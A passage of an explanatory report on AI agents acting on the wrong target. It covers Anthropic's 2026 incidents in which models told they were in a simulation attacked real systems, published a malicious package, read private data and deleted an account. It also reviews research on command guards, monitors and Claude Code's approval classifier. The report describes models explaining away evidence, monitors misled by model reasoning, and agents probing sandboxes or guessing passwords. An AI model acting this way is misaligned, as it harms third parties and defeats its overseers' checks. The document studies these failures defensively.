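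Prisma advises agents never to delete data without a person's confirmation, except in a throwaway database created for the current task. Mistakes there do little harm, so an agent can have full permissions and try a risky repair as many times as needed. For the final step on production, Prisma has announced a service that will take a backup and then run migrations for the agent, so that the agent never holds the database password. The agent could still request a bad migration, but it couldn't send arbitrary commands to the database.

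The objection is weak in the PocketOS case. The agent's task was in staging, and by Crane's account nothing in it required permission to change production. With a staging-only token and no access to any other, the agent could not have got past the credential mismatch and would have had to ask Crane for the right login. The objection is strongest when a service offers only too little access or far too much, because people under pressure will choose too much. Railway has said it will reconsider how it presents its tokens.

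## Anthropic, 2026: models told they were in a simulation reach real systems

The agent at PocketOS never checked which environment its target belonged to. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same year, Anthropic's models worked for hours among signs that they had reached real companies' systems, and attacked those systems anyway.

The models were taking cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises. In each test, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. Anthropic runs such tests before it releases a model, without the safeguards that normally block hacking. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't list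 which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three of the four incidents. The company found the fourth in August, and its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), covers all four. The four incidents span seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

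### What three models made of the evidence

During the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name. At its 81st action, it noted that the registry's defences against bots looked like the real internet. At its next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a genuine attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

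From then on, the model interpreted new evidence to fit that conclusion. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and one of them leaked a login that the model used to enter a security company's database.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did test its surroundings. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens working out whether this internet was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but one reply came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets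 and broke into one. About 600 actions after its tests, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

After some 1,800 actions, mostly against its assigned target, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It correctly wrote that the website was real, and it counted 433 real users. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. It mistook the same company for its target in three other runs.

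### Fresh copies read the same outputs

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence that it was on a real system. Each output that the model's commands had returned during the incident was shown to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it had described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it hadn't addressed whether the output was real.

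The two figures measure slightly different things. The copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the incident. They also hadn't seen the prompt, whose false statement about the internet gave the original model a fair reason to lean towards thinking it was in a simulation.

But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model's answers changed while the prompt stayed the same. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Twice during the run, the harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. The share fell after the first summary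 and rose to about 40% after the second, so shortening the history doesn't reliably help.

The gap was smaller for the research model, which had read 31% of the evidence from its testing period as pointing to the real internet, while fresh copies read 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the testing period, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

In terminal work, a harness could use a fresh copy of the model to check how an agent interprets command output. Suppose an agent expects a staging server, but two hundred steps into the task, `hostname -f` returns `db1.prod.example.com`. The agent may decide that someone cloned the server from production and forgot to rename it, which sounds reasonable because this does happen. A fresh copy that gets only the task, the expected name and the output would judge the mismatch without the agent's earlier decisions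 in its context.

It matters that the second reader doesn't start from the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about half when the reasoning was removed. According to Anthropic, the monitor had concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated.

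The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. When given just the commands and their output, the monitor flagged nothing. A second reader could therefore judge the output first and read the agent's reasoning afterwards. Anthropic tested its fresh copies to study the incidents, not as a safeguard, so it is unknown how well such a reader would work on ambiguous host names.

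### Evidence that changes the words but not the action

The researchers also wanted to know which evidence would have stopped the models. They used resampling, in which they cut off a saved transcript at a chosen point, edited something in it, such as the last output, and let the model continue from there many times. If they needed more than one step, another model simulated the computer's replies. A grading model then counted how often the harmful action followed. Comparing edited and unedited versions shows whether the edit made a difference.

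| Where the replay starts | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Output made to look more like a real system | The model says the target may be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acts outside the sandbox as often as before (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5, same test | A line stating that the host is on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, but 22% look for a simulated way to upload |
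| Research model, where it originally stopped | None | 5.5% stop within 10 steps |
| Research model, same point | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | None stop |
| Research model, same point | A statement that the systems are real, inserted into its reasoning | All stop |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | None | About 69% act against the company's site |
| Opus 4.7, same attack | A registration record showing an established business | About 67% act against it |
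| Opus 4.7, same attack | A notice on the site that access isn't permitted | About 23% act against it, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same attack | A note in the instructions prohibiting access | None act against it |

Mythos 5's results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on identity checks. More realistic evidence changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but not what it did. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

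A check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does. An agent that runs `hostname`, reads the name of a production server, explains it away and then deletes the files has gained nothing from the check. To avoid this, the agent can decide what it will do for each possible result before running the command. If it would go ahead whatever the output, it doesn't need the check. If a wrong name should stop it, the shell can enforce that with the joined comparison described in the Cursor case.

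Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. An agent with the rule "never change production" can fail in the same way if it also decides, case by case, what counts as production.

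### Reminders and ways out

A reminder worked best immediately before the action. The researchers inserted a user message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems its task named. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one step of its own since the message, and in 40% after three steps. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7, and suspects that a model can continue a course of action mainly because it has already started.

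In a long terminal session, the reminder of which hosts and changes are permitted is often a line in the user's first message, hundreds of commands earlier. A harness could repeat it just before any command that deletes or overwrites something. This adds a few words to the context and doesn't require the user to be present.

The models also lacked a way to give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command meant for this, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an unrelated party's machine and read one person's private information.

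When the researchers gave the research model a working exit and promised not to penalise it for leaving, it abandoned the task every time within four steps of losing its target. In replays from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it did so only 40% of the time. An agent on a server needs the same option. Before it starts looking for another machine, it has to know that "I couldn't reach staging and changed nothing" is an acceptable end to the task.

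### A real target and a permitted one

More evidence that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, because it had already recognised this. When Anthropic asked it during the replayed attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. It rated an arrangement between the organisers and a real company as the most likely explanation.

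The model's only evidence of an arrangement was the matching name and the working connection, and its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it had no such permission. The question strongly hints at the right answer, so these replies don't show that the model had already identified the lack of permission. They do suggest that asking who granted a permission gets a better answer than asking whether one exists.

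An identity check would therefore not have helped Opus 4.7. It would have identified the machine, but not who had given the model permission to change it. It is easy to confuse the two at a terminal. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old backups on `db1`, in a session already logged in to a server. The agent runs `hostname -f` and gets `db1.prod.example.com`. This identifies the current host, but the user may have meant the `db1` in staging.

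The machine's name fits the task, the agent can reach it, and the login works, but none of these facts gives the agent permission to act there. They are facts that misled Opus 4.7 or could be mistaken for permission. An open login shows that somebody had a reason to use that server, perhaps to read a log file an hour earlier. The token at PocketOS could delete volumes, though its owner had created it to manage domains.

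Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it and cover the kind of change as well as the machine. Before running a destructive command, an agent should be able to point to an instruction that names both the server and the change. If it can't, it should ask, even when every check of its location has passed. Opus 4.7 mostly respected the notice on the company's site, which suggests that a login message such as "production: no changes without approval" could restrain some agents. But 23% of replays still involved reading the company's pages or data, so such a message can't replace permissions that the server enforces.

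### From a mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July, the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as people intend). The models had believed a false statement, arguably with good reason, and had done what the test asked. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

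On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still counted the false prompt and the shared company name as contributing causes. The September report calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and takes back the earlier claims about belief, saying Anthropic should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. The encouraging stop also turned out to be rare, with a rate of 5.5% in the replays.

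Some outside researchers had objected to the July report because a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it acts, and because three models in three different exercises can't be ranked by which one stopped. The July report had itself warned that the exercises were not a controlled comparison. The models wrote their reasoning before and during their actions, unlike the PocketOS agent's confession, but that reasoning can still be an excuse.

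Other critics mainly blame the people running the tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and other companies' incidents "was that they weren't being monitored". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four environments.

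Both are right that a sealed or monitored environment would have prevented the harm, and Anthropic agrees about isolation. But a false statement about the internet can't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. It only partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour, since that model kept going when the researchers strengthened the evidence. The September account fits the experiments better than the July one.

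Whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed in the simulation is still unclear. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and these detected a sign of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false text. The answer may not matter much to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a server, because the deleted files are lost whether the agent was insincere or had talked itself into a mistake.

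Almost all the figures come from Anthropic, which was investigating its own models, and from grading models. Anthropic couldn't check all of the grading models' judgements by hand. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. Irregular said in July that it was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

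By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on the incidents. Its other reviews of Anthropic that autumn covered different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

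### Where the bias may come from

Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Many training tasks take place on mock websites, where "this is a simulation" is the correct conclusion, so models may lean towards it whenever they are unsure. In a few of these tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless steps and justified them by saying that nothing was real. In one example from the report, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card.

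Anthropic had also prepared impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete them. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (least) to 10 (most), a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

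### Newer models in a simulated replication

To see how other models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Another model, the auditor, simulated the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

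Anthropic advises caution about these rates. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it. The company also doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in real use. The newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here.

That last caveat matters less if a model can't reliably tell the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats it separately because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

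AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for claiming that people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model has written that it is in a simulation.

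A low rate in the replication also doesn't rule out a serious incident. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than either of the newer models, even though it had attacked a real company in four earlier runs. The replication tests for some of the same mistakes, but Opus 4.7's mistake in those runs depended on a coincidence of names.

In replays of the original transcripts, Mythos 5.1 backed off more often than the models that had caused the incidents. But at the point where the research model had recognised a real company and stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in only about 14% of replays, and Opus 5 never did.

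Another set of simulated tasks was closer to everyday terminal work, covering software engineering, data engineering and running servers. The model couldn't finish these tasks without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the newest model tested, in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate at 70%. Some models therefore push past a boundary to finish a task even when they haven't been asked to hack anything.

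### Instructions that stay true on any host

Anthropic now wants testers to list in their prompts what is in and out of scope, and to check beforehand that the task can be solved. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions. Its example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

The same change makes sense for an agent on a server. The description "You are on the staging server" is false if the session has moved or was never on staging, and it then gives the agent a reason to explain away a production host name. The instruction "Change files only on `db1.staging.example.com`, and stop if you are anywhere else" applies on any host, and it makes an unexpected host name a reason to stop. The evidence for this wording is indirect, but the reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays was an instruction of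 this kind.

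## Experiments with checks before a command runs

Anthropic's models saw plenty of evidence that they had reached real systems, and often explained it away. Software between the model and the shell can check a command without relying on the model's judgement. In 2026, researchers tested several such checks and measured what agents do when a machine doesn't match their task. Wrong-target errors are hard to catch when the host is the only thing wrong with the command. For example, a user might want old backups deleted on staging, but the agent sends `rm -r /srv/app/backups` in a production session.

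### Checking that a command can run

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts an agent's actions by three possible outcomes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect on the intended target.
- **Clean failure:** the action is refused or doesn't take effect, and the agent finds out and can try something else.
- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect on the wrong target without any error.

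Deleting the production backups would be a silent failure. Althoubi's aim is to turn silent failures into clean ones by refusing doubtful actions before they run. For shell commands, the software makes three checks:

1. It runs `bash -n`, which reads the command and reports syntax errors without executing anything.
2. It runs `which` to see whether the program is installed.
3. It compares the command's options with a list taken from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract a list, it skips this check.

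A command that fails either of the first two checks is blocked. An unknown option only produces a warning, because help texts are often incomplete.

Althoubi tested the checks on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a public collection, and the rest had a made-up program name, broken syntax or a false option. The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, always because the extracted list lacked a real option. Ignoring options with several letters after a single dash cut the false alarms to 7.0%. The change missed no additional errors, but none of the test's errors involved such options.

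The software caught every missing program and every syntax error, but this was guaranteed because Althoubi had used `which` and `bash -n` to confirm that those test commands were invalid. The study also provides little evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. All 42 commands in a small sample written by a Claude model were valid.

The command `rm -r /srv/app/backups` would pass all three checks on production because its syntax is correct, `rm` is installed and `-r` is a real option. Althoubi says that the checks cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. They could catch a wrong host only if the two machines happened to have different software.

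The study's other experiment, on code edits, is more relevant to wrong hosts. An agent can specify an edit by position, such as "replace lines 40–52", or by quoting the text to replace. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to Python files and then changed the files slightly, as another program might after an agent reads a file but before it makes the edit. When the lines had moved by one, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text never went to the wrong place, as long as the software rejected quotations that matched more than one passage. If the quoted text was missing, the edit failed and left the file unchanged.

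A command that doesn't name its target is like an edit by line number, because it acts on whatever is there. Joining a host name comparison to the command, as described in the Cursor case, works like quoting the text in an edit, because the command fails if the host doesn't match. A name alone can still be ambiguous, for example when two servers are called `db1`. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

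### Scoring what a command does

Valid commands can still be dangerous, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a guard that tries to recognise them. CARE first rewrites the command in a plain form, undoing tricks that hide its meaning. It then gives it four scores from 0 to 1:

- **Structure:** how the command is put together. Piping text into a shell scores 1, for example.
- **Meaning:** what the program does. Reading files scores 0, and wiping a disk scores 1.
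- **Path:** where it acts. Writing to a system directory scores 0.7, and writing to a temporary directory scores 0.
- **Pattern:** whether it matches one of 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores between these, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as an attempt to read a private key. Otherwise it uses a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to decide.

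On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. The same model judging every command by itself caught 67.3% and blocked 11.3%. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, caught more (82.3%) but blocked 45.9% of the safe commands.

The model made little difference to CARE's results on this set. It judged 23 commands and overruled the scores on three, all harmless file transfers between hosts.

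### A file transfer that the text can't settle

Liu and colleagues work through one such transfer:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

`rsync` copies files, here from the local folder `build` to the folder `/data/` on a machine called `gpu01`. CARE scores the command like this:

| Evidence | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning: transfers data over a network | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
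| Path: nothing sensitive | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pattern: transfer between hosts | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Structure: nothing unusual | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.345** |

The total is just under the limit for blocking, so the command goes to the model. The model classifies the command as safe, and `rsync` copies 42 files. The researchers had also labelled it safe, so they count the decision as correct.

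If the user had asked for the files to go to `gpu02`, the command would be wrong, but its text and score would be the same. The model receives only the command, the score and the evidence behind it, without the user's request or the conversation, so it can't detect that the agent chose the wrong machine.

The text also doesn't show which machine holds the local `build` folder or which machine `gpu01` currently points to. CARE's prompt tells the model to approve only routine, reversible actions, but whether this transfer is reversible depends on what `/data/` already contains. By default, `rsync` overwrites files there that have the same names but different contents.

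CARE would therefore treat `rm -r /srv/app/backups` the same way on staging and production. It looks up a few local details, such as the workspace folder and symbolic links, but these could be identical on both servers. The test set couldn't reveal this weakness because each command was labelled safe or dangerous regardless of where it ran.

A company could use CARE's strict setting on production. That setting blocks any command that scores 0.20 or more, so it would have blocked this transfer. But the setting would have to follow the session whenever it moved to another host, and CARE evaluates each command separately, without tracking the session.

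### Choosing the right object

A check has to compare the command with what the user wanted to catch a wrong target. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested this in simulated office software, with tasks such as emailing a colleague or cancelling a meeting. They gave 60 tasks to five models using six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. No run used the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required the agent to act, 24% to 26% of runs acted on the wrong object.

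The researchers sorted the tasks into eight kinds by how clearly each task identified the object. For each kind, the table gives an invented terminal equivalent and the error rate when the model acted without filtering or extra checks.

| Kind of task | Terminal equivalent | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Only one server is called `db1` | 0% |
| Name collision | Staging and production each have a `db1` | 20% |
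| Document version | `config.yml` and `config-old.yml` | 0% |
| Temporal (depends on date or recency) | "The backup from before the upgrade" | 100% |
| Account collision | A customer has a test account and a live one | 0% |
| Near duplicate | Two copies of one repository | 0% |
| Cross-system | A server, a database and a project share a name | 20% |
| Truly ambiguous | "Delete the old backups", when two servers have some | 100% |

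The test had only 60 tasks, with few of each kind, so the zeros don't show that near duplicates are safe in general. The 100% for truly ambiguous tasks is partly a result of the test's rules. Nothing in those tasks identified a single object, so the researchers counted any action as an error, and these methods didn't let the agent ask.

The two remaining methods add a check between choosing a tool and using it. Each tool has a list of objects that must be identified first, such as the recipient of an email. For each object, the agent finds possible matches and estimates how well each fits the request. It may act only if the best match is good enough and clearly better than the second best. If staging's `db1` scored 0.85 and production's scored 0.80, the agent would have to ask, even though 0.85 is high. One method also required the agent to record its evidence for each match.

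Both gates reduced wrong-object actions to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% with direct action to 32% with the simpler gate and 26% with the gate that required evidence. The comparison also favours the gates, because a model allowed to ask questions might have guessed less often without a gate.

This kind of gate comes closest to catching the wrong-host deletion, but it would need two additions. Because `rm -r /srv/app/backups` doesn't name a host, the harness would have to require the agent to identify the host before any deletion. The gate would also need an identity check, because it establishes which server the user means but doesn't test whether the session is on that server. The experiments didn't cover servers or other infrastructure.

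### When the expected problem isn't there

Another sign that an agent may be on the wrong host is that it can't find the problem it was sent to fix. For example, if the user says that staging's disk is full but `df -h` shows plenty of free space, the agent should report the mismatch before deleting anything.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to a similar mismatch. They gave eight models 102 software repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. They set rules for the correct response to each fault and tested the agents with and without a tool for asking a person for help.

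| Fault | Correct response | Correct without help tool | Correct with help tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier, such as a read-only disk | Stop and report the work as unverified, or ask for help | 51% | 86% |
| Testing blocked, such as unreadable test files | Finish and report the work as unverified, or ask for help | 44% | 52% |
| Temporary fault, such as a Git command that fails once | Retry, then finish the repair | 93% | 91% |
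| Reported bug already absent | Report this and change nothing, or ask for help | 11% | 12% |

Agents handled temporary faults well but did very badly when the bug described in the task did not exist. A temporary fault produces an error message, and the usual response of retrying is correct. When the bug does not exist, every command works, and the agent has to infer from normal results that the task is mistaken. The wrong-host deletion is more like the nonexistent bug, because the deletion command would also succeed.

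In 66% to 96% of the runs without the help tool, depending on the model, the agent had successfully run the relevant code before changing anything, so lack of evidence doesn't explain most of the failures. Skill at repairing code didn't help the models respond correctly when the bug was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the most code under normal conditions but never responded correctly to a missing bug, while Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired the least and responded correctly most often, in 30% of runs.

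The rule is strict because even a harmless edit counts as a failure. In a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B on other tasks, only 13 of 102 runs ended correctly under this rule, but the final code still passed the official tests in 86. Unnecessary edits to working code often do no damage, but an unnecessary command on a server could, for example if it deletes backups when the disk isn't full.

The help tool made the most difference when a lasting barrier blocked the agent. Without the tool, agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to show that they needed outside help, but then made about 39 more calls on average. Some guessed passwords or tried to read protected credentials. With the tool, agents made about 18 calls on average after that point, and the share of runs with such unsafe requests fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

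Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that detects patterns of errors and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. In the follow-up, it sent no reminders when the bug was absent, because no errors matched. It would presumably also send none if an agent successfully deleted files on the wrong server.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of whether agents act or hold back when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a conflicting record, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would have scored zero.

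Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something irreversible. One cancelled a flight, then found that it couldn't book the replacement. The equivalent at a terminal is deleting files before checking the host name. The models in both studies are older than the best current ones, which may do better.

### What checking costs

The checks are fast. Althoubi's check took about 2.6 milliseconds per command after the software had read a program's help text, which could take a few seconds the first time. CARE averaged 2.3 milliseconds, or 0.3 without the model. Asking the model about every command took about 46 milliseconds. The model ran on the researchers' own powerful hardware, so a remote service could be slower.

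False alarms are a bigger problem because most commands are harmless. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates its developers report for their main test set, CARE would block 76 of the dangerous commands and about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

On 300 ordinary shell tasks, CARE blocked one command, and the agent solved 57.0% of the tasks, compared with 57.3% without a guard. Granite Guardian blocked 131 commands, and the success rate fell to 36.7%. When the agent had up to five turns per task, Granite Guardian blocked 529 commands, because the agent could try again and be blocked again.

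Using a model to reduce false alarms can also let more harmful commands through. In another test, the researchers ran 600 commands that a model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without a guard, 75% ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules cut this to 37%, but the figure was 52% when the model decided the doubtful cases. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it more willing to approve them.

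Needless questions were the main drawback of the gates for choosing an object. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that their gates never asked an unnecessary question, but they counted only questions about tasks labelled unambiguous. Many other tasks had a single correct answer that the agent could have worked out. Their figures imply that the simpler gate held back in about 60% of all runs even though such an answer existed. Compared with acting directly, this gate prevented 78 wrong actions in 300 runs, but the agent completed 127 fewer tasks. That trade-off could be worthwhile for deleting a database but not for listing files.

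Agents can also ask for help too early. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, agents with the help tool gave up in ten of 816 runs on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and they left the code unrepaired in all ten.

An agent may skip even an easy check, because checking takes effort every time and rarely finds anything. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TAP* with 1,295 tasks in which a harmless request hid a serious danger in an average of 12% of runs. One such danger would be a command for a test server whose address actually led to production. The agent could discover the danger by checking first, but each check slightly lowered its reward.

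In that case, three small open models avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of runs. Telling them to be cautious helped a little, reducing Qwen3-8B's harm rate from 92% to 86%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the problem worse. Under GRPO, a common method, a model attempts each task several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above average. Skipping the check usually scored higher, so the trained Qwen3-8B caused harm in nearly every dangerous run. Larger penalties for harm didn't fix this, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts. Once the harmful attempt is far below the rest, lowering its score further barely changes what the model learns.

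Dong and colleagues changed the method to give bad outcomes much more weight. An attempt two standard deviations below the group's average counts about 55 times as much as an average one. This reduced Qwen3-8B's harm rate to 67%, and the model still completed 99% of the safe tasks. It caused no harm in a second set of tests, but the 67% rate in the first is far too high to leave checking a production server up to the model.

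## Claude Code: approval by a person or by a classifier

Agents often skip their own checks, so a person or another system has to approve their riskier commands. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, and waits for a person to approve or reject them. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, makes that decision instead.

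Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### What the person and the classifier can see

A Manual request contains little information. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four possible answers. The request doesn't name the host, so someone with several terminals open has to know which machine this one is on. But that person can scroll up to earlier output, look in another window or ask a colleague, and may remember logging in to production an hour ago.

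Fixed rules settle many routine actions without the classifier, which reviews most other shell commands in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage reasons about the command at more length and can overrule the first.

The requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier don't include terminal output. According to Anthropic, they contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups such as file reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design and adds that even the full command may not be enough, because `make clean` can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's servers do the review instead. The documentation doesn't specify whether that review includes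 terminal output, so users can't assume it does.

The classifier doesn't receive command output, which is often the only evidence of which host the agent is on. Suppose a user starts Claude Code on a database server and asks it to delete `/srv/app/backups` on staging. The agent runs `hostname -f`, which prints `db1.prod.example.com`, but it overlooks the mismatch and proposes `rm -r /srv/app/backups`. By default, the classifier blocks the permanent deletion of files that existed before the session. A user message that specifically describes the action can lift that block, and this user did ask to delete that directory. The classifier doesn't receive the host name that would reveal the mistake.

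When a command names its target host, as in `ssh db1.prod.example.com rm -r /srv/app/backups`, the classifier can compare that host with the user's request. Anthropic's default rules also treat any host with `prod` in its name as sensitive, and users can add hosts whose names don't show that they are sensitive. The host name comparison from the Cursor case helps in the same way when the agent puts it in the same command as the deletion, because the command then includes the name of the intended server.

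Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and adds to the classifier's input whether there is any such work. A developer could do something similar for the host name with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a set point. One kind of hook runs after a tool call and can add text to the classifier's input.

### Why the classifier gets no output

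Anthropic leaves the output out because files and web pages can contain text written to hijack an agent, an attack called prompt injection, and this text can't influence a classifier that never reads it. Claude Code also removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March article on the design, reports that the classifier did worse on a test set of risky actions when the output and explanations were both included. That fits the company's later cybersecurity incidents, in which a monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning.

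The classifier can't determine where a target came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. At PocketOS, a classifier of this kind would have received the storage volume's identifier but nothing to show that the volume belonged to production.

Auto mode might still have stopped the agent earlier. Anthropic wants it to block an agent that meets a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens, which is almost exactly what Crane described. It is also meant to block an agent that guesses its target, as when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic adapted both examples from its internal log of incidents, which also includes attempts to run migrations against a production database.

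### A dangerous command among routine ones

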